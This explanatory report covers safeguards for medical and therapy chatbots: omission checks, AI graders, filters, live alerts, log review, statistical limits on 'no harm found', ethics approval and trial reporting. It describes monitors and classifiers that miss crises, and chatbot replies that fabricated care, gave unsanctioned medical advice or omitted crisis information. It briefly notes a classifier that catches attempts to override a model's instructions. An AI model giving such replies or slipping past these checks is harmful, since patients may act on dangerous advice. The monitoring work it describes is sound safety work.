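Medicine lists are safer when an ordinary program prints them from the prescribing record and the model explains only what each medicine is for. The printed list must also include any medicines the patient should stop taking, which a list of current prescriptions leaves out.

Simply asking an AI grader whether anything is missing doesn't work well. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of consultation notes that differed by a single error and tested whether AI graders would score the flawed note lower. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight grader designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers think this is because a missing fact leaves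 no text for the model to examine.

The graders improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the good ones. Another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, so both missed most of the notes with omissions. The task is easier when a hospital supplies its own list of required items, because the grader doesn't have to work out which items to look for.

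But listing the facts first may not help a model write. When Asgari and colleagues had the model do this before writing its notes, serious omissions in 25 notes rose from 24 to 47 and serious fabrications rose from 4 to 25. A newer model might do better.

Lin and colleagues' program can also find omissions. It takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary. But it learned what matters from what doctors included when writing for other doctors about 5,000 hospital stays, so it may miss things that only the patient needs, such as when to remove a dressing.

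Clinicians can also miss errors when they sign off on drafts. An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with that draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* quotes a physician who warns that busy clinicians easily copy and paste a computer's text without noticing its errors.

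Checking also uses much of the time the model saves. Stanford University (2026) reports that physicians in the Stanford pilot thought they were saving more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but time logs showed they saved three at most. A hospital that expects to save ten minutes may schedule too little time for the check. The hospital can measure how well sign-off works by removing a required item from some test drafts and counting how many clinicians notice.

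### Applying the same test to a recap

There are very few published error rates for recaps. The raters in the ANTIDOTE trial graded each conversation as a whole, so a recap that omitted a key point may have lowered the grade only slightly.

Recaps are in one respect easier to check than discharge summaries, because the approved text is short and the key points a recap must keep have already been identified. But the patient reads the recap immediately, which leaves no time for a clinician to sign it. The safest solution is to display the approved instructions again, as in the colonoscopy plan.

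If a model writes the recap, a program should check it against the key points before the patient sees it, confirm that every time and dose matches exactly, and show the approved text instead if any check fails. Even if each of eight key points independently has a 99% chance of being included, about 8% of recaps will omit at least one.

Staff can measure the error rate before launch by generating several hundred recaps and marking each key point as present, missing or wrong. The test should include long conversations and conversations in which the patient makes a mistake. For example, if a patient writes that she will drink water until she arrives, the model may repeat that mistake as an instruction in the recap.

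## Finding harmful content: filters, alerts and log review

Testing before launch finds the mistakes a chatbot makes often. Some of the worst mistakes are rare or follow messages no tester thought to try, so staff also need ways to catch harm once people are using the chatbot. A filter checks a message before the person sees it. An alert notifies staff of a problem while there is still time to help. Log review means reading or scoring stored conversations afterwards.

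| Method | What it can prevent | What it can only discover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The person reading a harmful reply | Nothing more, unless staff look at what it blocked | It also blocks good replies and misses subtle errors |
| Alert | The person acting on a harmful reply, or coming to harm after disclosing a danger | The harmful reply itself, which the person has already read | Someone has to be on duty |
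| Log review | The same harm to later users | Harm to this person, unless the reading is quick | It takes a lot of staff time |

Monitoring is best documented for therapy chatbots. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) found only eight studies of chatbots that support cancer patients and their carers, and these often reported little or nothing about safety risks. The monitoring methods from therapy trials can also be used for AI guides, such as one that prepares patients for a colonoscopy. However, the alarm rates from those trials don't apply, because people surely tell a therapy chatbot more about suicidal thoughts than they would tell such a guide.

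### Filters in the Woebot trial

Woebot is a therapy chatbot that began as a scripted one. In October 2023 its makers gave 81 adults a version with generated replies and 79 a rule-based version for two weeks, as Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, report. Participants never exchanged messages with the language model directly. Several checks stood in between:

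1. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, looked for signs that the person intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it found any, the message did not go to the model, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier looked for gibberish, unrelated questions and attempts to override the model's instructions, and steered the person back to the exercise.
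3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words.
4. Microsoft's standard filter checked both the prompt and the reply for content such as hate and self-harm.
5. A program checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words.

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and checked for advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. They found none. There were no serious adverse events, and the researchers did not link any adverse events to the app.

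The readers noted four undesired replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, Woebot told someone who had said only that they were hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That reply could seriously harm a person with a drinking problem, but it broke none of the four rules. The published success rate of 100% therefore means only that the replies followed those rules, not that they were harmless.

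The trial also can't show how much harm the filters prevented. No group used the model without them, and Campellone and colleagues don't report how many replies the filters stopped. They suggest a study that removes the layers one at a time. They all worked for Woebot's maker, and the readers came from their team.

The first classifier flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people in the generative group, although the trial had excluded anyone with a suicide attempt in the past year or a current plan. The article doesn't report how many of the flags were correct. Showing someone a helpline they don't need does little harm, but if each flag had triggered a call to a nurse instead, there would have been at least 20 calls in two weeks.

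Standard filters are of limited use for an AI guide because they look for content such as hate and self-harm, not errors such as a wrong fasting time. To catch these errors, a filter has to compare the reply with the approved text, and the one tried on colonoscopy answers removed only a fifth of the strongest model's wrong replies. Developers can also use a second model to look for unsuitable replies in general. *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* describes such a filter. The researchers wrote more than 200 examples of bad replies and used them to choose the best prompt for it.

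Filtering what the person writes is probably easier than filtering the chatbot's answers. A program can recognise that a message mentions chest pain or insulin and show fixed text, without judging whether a generated answer would be right. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 generative chatbots, one of which bypassed ChatGPT in this way whenever a high-risk topic came up.

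### Alerts and live staff in the Therabot trial

In a trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, staff read every reply after the chatbot had sent it and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Heinz and colleagues published the randomised trial in March 2025. In it, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder used Therabot for four weeks, with optional use for four more, while another 104 people were on a waiting list.

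Crisis Now describes three responses when a conversation suggested a crisis. The chatbot kept talking and tried to help, a flashing button offered a direct connection to crisis lines and emergency services, and a team member called or texted the person to assess the danger. The word "alert" can mean either of the last two. A button on the screen works only if the distressed person presses it, and it does not notify staff.

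The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 28 times, 15 times because of a safety concern, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because of a bad reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Live monitoring was still needed even though the trial had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts at enrolment.

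About 95% of the 106 participants used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. Staff made one correction for every eight participants, or about one for every 2,000 replies if each message got one reply. The rate per participant is more useful for a hospital's planning, because its staff will be phoning people.

Correcting a reply after it is sent is less effective than filtering it first, because the person has already read the advice and may have followed it. The size of the difference depends on how soon staff read the reply, which the published summaries of the trial don't report. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz said after the trial that the team has to be ready to intervene "possibly right away".

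Olisaeloka and colleagues call Therabot's supervision the most rigorous in their review, but think that reading every message won't scale. They suggest using classifiers to pick out conversations for people to read. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot of this approach. The developers deliberately made the alert system sensitive, and 8% of participants triggered it at least once. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none warranted a phone call. The pilot excluded people at high risk, so a hospital with a broader group of patients should expect more work.

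If a system has never raised an alert, it may not have been tested. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* reports 48 sessions between a chatbot and simulated patients. Some of these patients were designed to be suicidal, but none said so outright, and the crisis procedure never started. In the student therapy pilot described in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could watch the conversations and the system was supposed to alert them to harmful content, but no such alert occurred. Staff should therefore trigger alerts on purpose, including at night and at weekends, and time how long someone takes to respond. A named person should also be responsible for acting on alerts.

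### Checking for crises that the alarm missed

Ash is a generative chatbot that Slingshot AI trained on therapy transcripts and other mental health material. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 299 American adults who used it for depression or anxiety. Automatic classifiers flagged 76 of the 7,493 sessions, about 1%, as possible crises. Clinicians read all 76 and confirmed that the chatbot had escalated each one correctly. A session counted as escalated if the chatbot told the person how to reach human support, a crisis line or the emergency services, whether or not anyone then contacted them.

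To look for crises that the classifiers had missed, the researchers also checked a random 1,200 sessions and found none. This is good evidence, but missed crises could still make up as much as 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 in the whole pilot. In that case, the classifiers would have caught 76 of 95 crises, or 80%.

A larger study of the same chatbot suggests that the live classifier does miss some cases. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI grader searched them all, and psychologists read those that it had flagged but the live classifier had not. They confirmed 80 genuine cases. The classifier and the AI grader had both flagged another 456. If all of those were genuine, the classifier missed about 15% of the known cases.

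In 77 of the 80 cases, the chatbot had given the person crisis information without prompting from the classifier. When two safeguards work in different ways, each can catch cases that the other misses. For example, one user had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to it. The classifier didn't react to the code, but the chatbot responded properly because it had the earlier explanation.

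At the larger study's rate, the pilot's 1,200 sessions should have contained about five misses, but its clinicians found none. The pilot had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians may have counted only clear crises, which could explain the difference. Hull and colleagues accurately cite the larger study as showing no missed escalations in suicide-related conversations, but they leave out three conversations about self-harm in which the person got no crisis information. Slingshot AI employees took part in both studies, and neither study shows whether people used the help the chatbot suggested.

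### How to run a log review

Reviewers have to define harm before they read any logs. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies they reviewed had defined an adverse event, and later accounts of the Therabot trial disagree as a result. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the trial as having had no adverse events, while Olisaeloka and colleagues count its 13 replies containing inappropriate medical advice as adverse events.

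The definition of harmful content should include what the user writes. More than half of the Therabot interventions were for safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. A reviewer who read only the chatbot's replies could easily have missed these. Similarly, a patient using an AI guide may mention in passing that she has been vomiting since lunch or has nobody at home, and the chatbot may simply continue with the next step.

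Reviewers also need a severity scale that sets a deadline and a way to reach staff for each level. The scale below is an example for colonoscopy preparation.

| Severity | Example | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger now | The patient writes that she has fainted, or that she wants to die | Minutes, through a live alert | The nurse on duty calls her or sends help |
| Could injure or spoil the procedure | The chatbot says that she can drink water until she arrives | Before she would act on it | A nurse phones with the right instruction |
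| Upsetting but not dangerous | The chatbot scolds her for asking twice | A few days | Staff apologise and look for the cause |
| Minor fault | A reply is long and repetitive | The next revision | Developers correct it |

How often staff need to read the chatbot's logs depends on how soon patients will act on its answers. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* describes a study in which staff read the conversations two or three times a week to look for alarming suggestions. This seems reasonable for a habit that people change over weeks. But a patient who gets a wrong answer about lunch the day before her colonoscopy will have eaten before the next review. In the last days before a procedure, staff need to read the logs within hours or rely on fixed text and filters.

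Two people should read each log separately and record their verdicts before they discuss them, with a third to settle disagreements. Stamatis and colleagues worked this way, and their two psychologists agreed on 97% of the conversations. If there aren't enough readers, two people can first read the same portion of the logs to find out how often a single reader would miss something.

In a pilot, staff can usually read every conversation. At three minutes each, 400 conversations take each reader about 20 hours. A busy service won't be able to read everything, so it should read every log that contains an alert, a complaint, a question about medicines or a restatement that failed repeatedly, plus a random sample of the rest. Most of the harm will be in the first group, but staff need the random sample to estimate how common harm is among conversations that raised no suspicion.

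### Harm that contains no harmful words

A reviewer looking for offensive or dangerous text will miss most omissions. For example, a patient might write, "I'm on insulin. Can I have apple juice?" and the chatbot might answer that apple juice is a clear liquid and therefore allowed. The reply is polite and agrees with the instructions, but it is dangerous because it doesn't tell her to ask staff about her insulin. Neither a list of banned words nor a quick human reading will catch this omission.

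The three failures in the Ash conversations were also omissions. In one, the chatbot got the person to promise to contact somebody but gave no hotline. In another, it talked the person out of self-harm, and the person later thanked it. Someone searching for bad replies might have marked that conversation as a success. The psychologists found the fault because they counted any conversation as a failure if a person mentioned suicide or self-harm and the chatbot gave no crisis information.

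A hospital can write similar rules for an AI guide, each with a trigger and a required response:

- If the patient mentions a medicine, the reply must contain the approved instruction for it or a deferral.
- If she has nobody to take her home, the chatbot must notify staff.
- If she says that she has eaten a forbidden food, the reply must tell her to call the hospital.
- Whatever she asks, the conversation must contain every key point before it ends.

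The reviewer then searches for the trigger and checks for the response. An ordinary program can do some of this, such as listing every conversation that contains the name of a medicine but no deferral.

### What "no harm found" proves

If 1% of conversations contain something harmful, each one has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 300 in a row are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At any higher rate, it would be less likely. The 95% upper limit on the harmful rate after 300 clean conversations is therefore about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean conversations is about 3/n. This "rule of three" works well when n is above 30.

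The rule assumes that the n items are independent, and one person's conversations aren't. Someone who is frightened, or who writes in a way the model handles poorly, will probably have trouble in several of them. If all of each person's conversations went well or badly together, 400 conversations with 100 people would provide no more information than 100 observations. It is therefore safer to count people than conversations. Drug safety specialists also count people, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which defines n as the number of patients studied.

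The rule also holds only if readers notice every harmful case. If they catch only 80% of them, reading 400 conversations is like reading 320 perfectly, so the limit must be divided by 0.8. The table applies both corrections to the ANTIDOTE trial, where deBettencourt and colleagues found no harmful or offensive content in the logs, and to the Woebot trial, where no reply broke the four rules.

| Trial and unit | Number examined | Upper limit | Upper limit if readers catch 80% |
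|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIDOTE, conversations | 400 | 0.75% | 0.94% |
| ANTIDOTE, participants | 100 | 3% | 3.75% |
| Woebot, generated replies | 2,207 | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Woebot, participants | 81 | 3.7% | 4.6% |

ANTIDOTE's raters graded slightly more than 400 conversations, so its first limit is a little under 0.75%. These are upper limits, and the true rates may well be far lower. But even if 100 participants received nothing harmful, a hospital that guides 2,000 patients a year can't rule out harmful content reaching 60 of its patients.

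The limit applies only to the kind of harm the reviewers looked for and to people like those they studied. ANTIDOTE's participants were healthy volunteers talking about a film. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long whenever a study reports zero events. A supplier that never reads its logs can truthfully report "no safety incidents", so the claim provides almost no information unless the supplier also answers these questions.

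### Sharing the reading with an AI grader

From the first day, an AI grader can rank the logs so that people read the most worrying ones first. This is fairly safe as long as people still read the rest. Letting the grader choose which logs go unread is much riskier, and staff should do so only after measuring how much harmful content it misses.

Stamatis and colleagues give the best example of such a check. Their AI grader judged every conversation four times. In the first batch, psychologists read every conversation that the grader had flagged at least once and the live classifier had missed. There were too many false alarms to keep up with, so in the second batch they read only conversations flagged at least three times. When they looked back at the first batch, they found that the person had received crisis information in all 318 conversations with only one or two flags or had not needed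 it, so the higher threshold would have reduced their reading without missing any known failure.

Clinicians then read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. At the higher threshold, the grader had flagged 11 of the 600. Six of those 11 concerned suicide or self-harm, and all six people had received crisis information. The clinicians found nothing in the other 589 that the grader should have flagged.

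This is encouraging, but six cases are very few. Although the AI grader caught all six, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Similarly, the review found that nobody in the 600 had gone without help, but the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 100 of the full 20,000 conversations, compared with the three failures actually found.

When harms are rare, it is hard to measure how many an AI grader misses. To show that it misses no more than 10% of cases, staff need a sample of about 30 cases in which it catches every one. If one conversation in 100 contains a case, they would have to read around 3,000 random logs to find that many. Staff can speed this up by adding invented conversations with known problems, including omissions and indirect hints, to the logs and counting how many the grader finds. Invented cases tend to be more obvious than real ones, so they can supplement the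 random sample but not replace it.

Checks for omissions should stay with human readers or fixed rules for longer than checks for other harms. When AI graders compared complete consultation notes with versions missing a fact, most did little better than chance. For all harms, people should repeat the whole check after any change to the chatbot or the AI grader, and keep reading some of the logs that passed every month.

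### Who may read the logs, and for how long

Reading the logs protects patients but also exposes their private information. Someone preparing for a procedure may mention an abortion, a drug habit or a violent partner. A hospital should let only a few named people open the logs, record each time they do, and show developers only what they need to correct a fault. According to Valley News (2026), only approved researchers see the conversations in the Therabot studies, and the team has never used those conversations to train the model. Heinz told the newspaper that the team runs its own model on the university's servers, rather than renting one, partly for privacy.

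Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Heinz points out that readers could probably still work out who someone is from what they wrote. A rare illness together with an appointment date would often be enough. Stamatis and colleagues withheld their transcripts from other researchers for this reason, even after removing identifying details.

Complete anonymity would also defeat the purpose of a quick review, because a reader who finds that a patient has the wrong fasting time must be able to reach her. A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes and let the nurse on duty look up the person when a log needs action. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention a proposed chatbot that would store conversations only on the user's own device, which would protect privacy very well but prevent anyone else from finding mistakes.

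Before they send their first message, people should know that staff may read what they write, who those staff are and how soon they will read it. The consent form in the smoking study told participants that staff would review their conversations, and how often. If patients don't know how soon staff will read the logs, they may assume that a nurse is reading along and type "I feel faint" instead of calling for help. The chatbot should keep the emergency number on the screen and, if nobody is reading live, say so plainly.

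Consent to research and model training should be separate from permission for safety review. The Ash audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from the rest, for instance in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product. A hospital that reviewed only volunteers' logs would have the same problem. It can instead make safety review a condition of using the chatbot, provided that patients who object can get their instructions from a person.

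Staff need the full text of the logs until the procedure is over and any harm has had time to become apparent, and longer if there is a complaint or an injury. Research rules or the law on medical records may set a minimum period. After that, the hospital can delete the conversations and keep the counts of errors, the version of the chatbot that made them, and reworded examples for its test set. The contract should require the supplier to delete its copies by the same deadline.

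## Getting a research study approved and supervised

Most studies on people need an ethics committee's approval, so research teams have to plan their filters, alerts and log reviews before the first participant arrives. Committees work mainly by reading documents in advance. These can include every message a scripted chatbot will send, but Allen and colleagues point out that nobody can approve a generative chatbot's replies beforehand.

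Committees closely check the written information for participants but leave most of the spoken explanation to the researchers. They can treat a generative chatbot similarly by approving the instruction text, the prompt and the rules for when staff step in. Allen and colleagues propose that committees audit a random sample of transcripts from consent chatbots once a study is running. Such audits would also suit an AI guide, but they would add work for committees, which usually rely on what researchers report.

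### Which rules are binding

The main US rules are the Common Rule, federal regulations that cover research conducted or funded by the departments that have adopted them. Other studies may have more freedom. For example, the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* policy lets the university's review committee adapt the federal criteria when a study poses minimal risk and no federal agency supports or regulates it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies of the products it regulates, whoever funds the studies. According to CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*, review committees have no federal regulations specific to AI, so they have to apply the general ones.

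The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), covers trials of medicines and biological products intended for submission to regulators. The Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines* adds that its principles may also apply to other trials of such products. A company testing a drug for approval would therefore have to follow the guideline when using a chatbot to explain the symptom diary, but a trial of a colonoscopy chatbot would probably fall outside it. The main text took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* page. A further annex, on trials run partly outside clinics, takes effect there on 15 January 2027. In the United States, the FDA adopted the guideline in September 2025 as guidance that is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*).

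According to an EMA training presentation, the guideline makes the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) accountable for any computer system it puts in place. A sponsor that rents a language model therefore can't rely on the supplier to decide whether the model is fit for the trial.

All AI-specific guidance written for US review committees is non-binding. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, deals mostly with datasets and privacy. It warns that much AI research follows the rules without adequately protecting participants. According to HHS, the US health department, the government abolished SACHRP on 31 March 2025.

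The most useful advice now is probably the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) from the MRCT Center, a research ethics centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) likewise propose matching the strictness of review to how mature an AI project is and how much it could affect people.

A university's policy applies only at that university, but researchers there usually can't get approval without following it. The University of Washington requires a supplementary form for studies covered by its AI guidance, and Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) prompts researchers to explain risks such as bias and invented content.

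### What the committee has to decide

Under the Common Rule, a committee must find that the study minimises risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule, requires procedures that do not "unnecessarily expose subjects to risk". This is a good argument for fixed text. If a program can display the approved dose, letting a model word it adds a risk without a matching benefit, unless the study is testing the model's wording.

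When weighing risks against benefits, the committee considers only those that come from the research. A patient who takes insulin already has some risk of low blood sugar, so the committee should ask how much higher that risk is with the chatbot than with the nurse who would otherwise give the instructions.

Under the MRCT Center's framework, committees first decide whether the AI is the intervention or only helps to run the study. AI that only helps to run the study, such as by answering participants' questions about the research, gets a checklist of nine questions and may fall outside the committee's review. An AI guide can do both, as in the ANTIDOTE trial, where the chatbot explained the diary, which is study administration, and taught the block game, which was the treatment. It would be safer for a committee to classify each conversation by the possible consequences of a chatbot error.

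The framework is also less helpful on supervision. Many of its questions are written for cases where a clinician sees the AI's output before it affects anyone's care. With an AI guide, the participant reads the output first and may act on it within minutes, so the committee needs to know how quickly staff would notice a wrong reply and reach the participant.

It must also decide what participants should know about the chatbot. The Common Rule doesn't mention chatbots, but it requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to join. That surely includes whether they will be talking to a machine. The MRCT Center raises the possibility of not telling participants about AI in some cases, such as when a device contains a fixed algorithm, but this hardly applies to a chatbot that holds a conversation. The consent form should disclose that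 the chatbot is a machine, and so should the chatbot's first message, because people may have forgotten the form by the time they start typing.

The committee also has to find out who can read what participants type, which may include the model's supplier as well as the research team. *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, lists what to tell people whose interviews an AI tool transcribes: where the recordings are kept, for how long, with what protection, and whether anyone will use them to train future models. Chatbot users should get the same information. Whether their data will be used for training matters most because, as the MRCT Center notes, data can't be removed from a model if someone withdraws from the study.

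A chat log can reveal who wrote it even if it contains no names. Under the Common Rule, however, information counts as identifiable only if the researcher can readily ascertain whose it is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The MRCT Center suggests asking whether data are "linkable" to a person, which is a better question for free text.

Finally, participants have to be able to reach a person. The Common Rule requires the consent information to say whom to contact with questions and whom to contact after an injury. In many studies this is an office number, but participants can use a chatbot at night. If no one is on duty then, the team can either restrict the chatbot's hours or show that waiting until morning would be harmless.

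### What the protocol should contain

The protocol is the document that describes exactly how researchers will run the study. For a study with an AI guide, it should include at least the following.

| Item | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | The supplier, the exact dated version and any settings that affect the replies | One product name can cover several models, and test results apply only to the model tested |
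| Full prompt | Every word, including prompts for models that judge restatements or filter replies | The prompt sets how strict the teach-back is, and a reviewer may notice a missing rule |
| Approved instruction text | The text, its key points and who approved it | Without it, nobody can say whether a reply is wrong |
| Topics to refuse | The list, the wording of the deferral and the person it leads to | A refusal helps only if the participant can then ask someone else |
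| Retry limit | The number of attempts and what happens after the last | Participants don't get stuck, and fewer pass by copying the answer |
| Stopping rule | What pauses the chatbot for one person, and what pauses the study | Researchers who want to finish a study shouldn't decide afterwards how much harm is too much |
| Log review plan | Who reads which conversations, and how soon | A late review can't prevent a participant from acting on a wrong reply |
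| Adverse event reporting | Definitions, deadlines and who reports to whom | Otherwise two teams may count the same event differently |
| Amendments | Which changes need approval, and what participants use in the meantime | A new model may behave differently from the one the committee approved |

The stopping rule needs to set the number of errors that would halt the study. For the worst errors, a single case should be enough, as in the Malaysian colonoscopy trial. For less serious errors, a team might pause the study if two or more of the first 50 participants receive a harmful reply. This rule has about a 9% chance of pausing the study needlessly if the true rate is one participant in 100, and about a 97% chance of pausing it if the rate is one in ten. These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful reply and read the logs during the study, while it can still be paused.

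Reports to the committee should cover dangerous replies as well as injuries. The Common Rule requires prompt reporting of "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others", and a problem can involve risk even if nobody is hurt. The federal office that oversees the rule gives the example of a participant who mistakenly receives ten times the planned dose and suffers no detectable harm. If a chatbot tells a participant to take ten times the planned dose and she ignores it, the team should report that too. The protocol can count dangerous replies and harmed participants separately.

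Unapproved changes are a bigger problem for chatbots than for most things a committee reviews. Researchers may not change an approved study until the committee agrees, except to remove an immediate hazard. They can therefore switch off a faulty chatbot at once, but they can't replace its model just because a newer one seems better. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the study changes without approval, so the team should use a dated version that the supplier has agreed not to alter.

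The MRCT Center recommends deciding in advance, by level of risk, which changes will trigger an amendment and a new review. Correcting a spelling mistake in a greeting could count as a minor change, which one experienced committee member can often approve without a full meeting. A new model should count as a major change, at least where a wrong reply could injure someone. The Center also suggests returning to an earlier model if performance gets worse. This won't work if the supplier has retired that model, so the protocol needs a fallback such as fixed text or a human guide. A change halfway through a trial also complicates the results, because early and late participants receive different interventions.

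### When the chatbot is an investigational device

In US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent a disease. Such a device is investigational when a study tests whether it is safe or effective for that purpose. A chatbot that tells patients how much insulin to take is almost certainly a device, while one that explains a symptom diary is not. A chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy is harder to classify. Repeating approved instructions is close to patient education, which the FDA mostly leaves alone, but personal advice about stopping a blood thinner is much closer to treatment.

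Developers sometimes hope to use the exemption for software that supports clinical decisions. An AI guide for patients fails two of the four conditions listed by the MRCT Center. The software must make its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently.

If the chatbot is an investigational device, the approvals its study needs depend on how dangerous it could be. A study of a "significant risk" device needs both the committee's approval and the FDA's permission, known as an investigational device exemption. A study of a device without significant risk can begin with the committee's approval alone, and the sponsor follows a shorter set of FDA requirements. The sponsor judges the risk first, but the committee can disagree, and the FDA can overrule both.

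A chatbot should be judged by the purpose of the whole system it belongs to. deBettencourt and colleagues write that they constrained ANTIDOTE's chatbot "without therapeutic or diagnostic intent", yet the system's full name ends with "Digital Therapeutic". The discrepancy mattered little with healthy volunteers, who had no disease to treat. In a trial with trauma patients, a committee should probably consider the chatbot part of the treatment, because the patients would learn the treatment from it.

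These boundaries may change. In August 2026, Applied Clinical Trials' *ACT Brief* (2026) reported that the FDA had proposed a way of regulating medical devices that use generative AI. The proposal isn't binding, but a team planning a long trial should ask the agency early how it would classify the chatbot.

### Two invented studies

The following two studies are invented. In the first, 60 healthy adults visit a university laboratory, where a chatbot teaches them to sort shapes on a screen. In the second, a chatbot guides 60 adults with type 2 diabetes at home for 12 weeks. Each participant in the second study has a plan from their doctor for changing their dose of long-acting insulin: add two units if blood sugar is above target three mornings in a row, and take less after a low reading. Both chatbots use the same model and teach-back routine.

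Suppose each chatbot accepts a restatement that omits an important point. The researchers lose some data because the volunteer has forgotten which key to press for red shapes, but the patient, who has forgotten the rule about low readings, takes more insulin after getting one and may lose consciousness in the night.

| Safeguard | Volunteers sorting shapes | Patients changing their insulin |
|---|---|---|
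| Committee review | Possibly exempt | Review by the full committee |
| Device decision | Not needed | Needed before the study starts, probably with the FDA involved |
| Who may join | Any adult who can use the program | Patients whose doctor agrees, excluding those with recent severe low blood sugar |
| Wording of the task | The model may word it | Fixed text, with an ordinary program calculating the dose within the doctor's limits |
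| Human help | An experimenter in the next room | A clinician on call day and night |
| Alarming messages | The experimenter checks on the person | Fixed emergency advice at once, and a live alert to the clinician |
| Log review | After each day's sessions | Before the patient's next dose |
| Outside supervision | Not needed | Clinicians outside the team who regularly review low readings and can stop the study |

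The first study may be exempt under the Common Rule's category for "benign behavioral interventions", which the MRCT Center summarises as brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect or to offend or embarrass anyone. A shape-sorting task easily qualifies. ANTIDOTE's film of car crashes and surgery probably would not, although that study's participants were also healthy volunteers. A study therefore doesn't qualify just because its participants are healthy.

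Both studies need some of the same safeguards. Volunteers also deserve to know that they are talking to a machine and who will read the log, and researchers need a plan in case one of them unexpectedly writes about wanting to die. Both protocols also need to specify a fixed model version and include the complete prompt.

The extra safeguards are expensive. A clinician on call for 12 weeks may cost more than the nurse the chatbot replaces, so the second study can't show by itself that the chatbot saves money. It could show how often the clinician had to step in, which a hospital would need to know before reducing supervision. The results would apply only to a chatbot supervised in the same way.

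### What the published report should disclose

Two checklists from 2020 set out what to disclose about trials of AI interventions: SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for results. Under CONSORT-AI, authors state which version of the AI they used, its inputs and outputs, how people interacted with it, and how its output affected care. They also report any analysis of its errors, or explain why they did none, and state whether and how others can access the AI.

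The CONSORT-AI checklist predates ChatGPT and has no item for prompts. Authors can also satisfy its item on access by stating that the system is proprietary. A trial report could therefore follow the checklist and still not disclose the chatbot's instructions.

A newer checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, or CHART (2025), covers studies that evaluate the health advice of generative chatbots. Authors should identify the model and version, supply their prompts and describe how they developed them, give the dates on which they used the chatbot, and state whether each question started a new conversation. CHART mostly concerns studies in which researchers put questions to a chatbot and rate the answers, so researchers running a trial in which an AI guide instructs patients should use it together with CONSORT-AI.

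Publishing the prompt matters because the prompt is a large part of what the trial tested. One sentence in it can determine whether the chatbot accepts "just water till I get there" as a correct restatement. The ANTIDOTE trial's prompt is unpublished, so another team repeating the trial would have to write its own. If that team found no benefit, nobody could tell whether the first result was a fluke or the second prompt was worse. If the original prompt were published, readers could also look for the cause of the pedantry that deBettencourt and colleagues report, and perhaps fix it.

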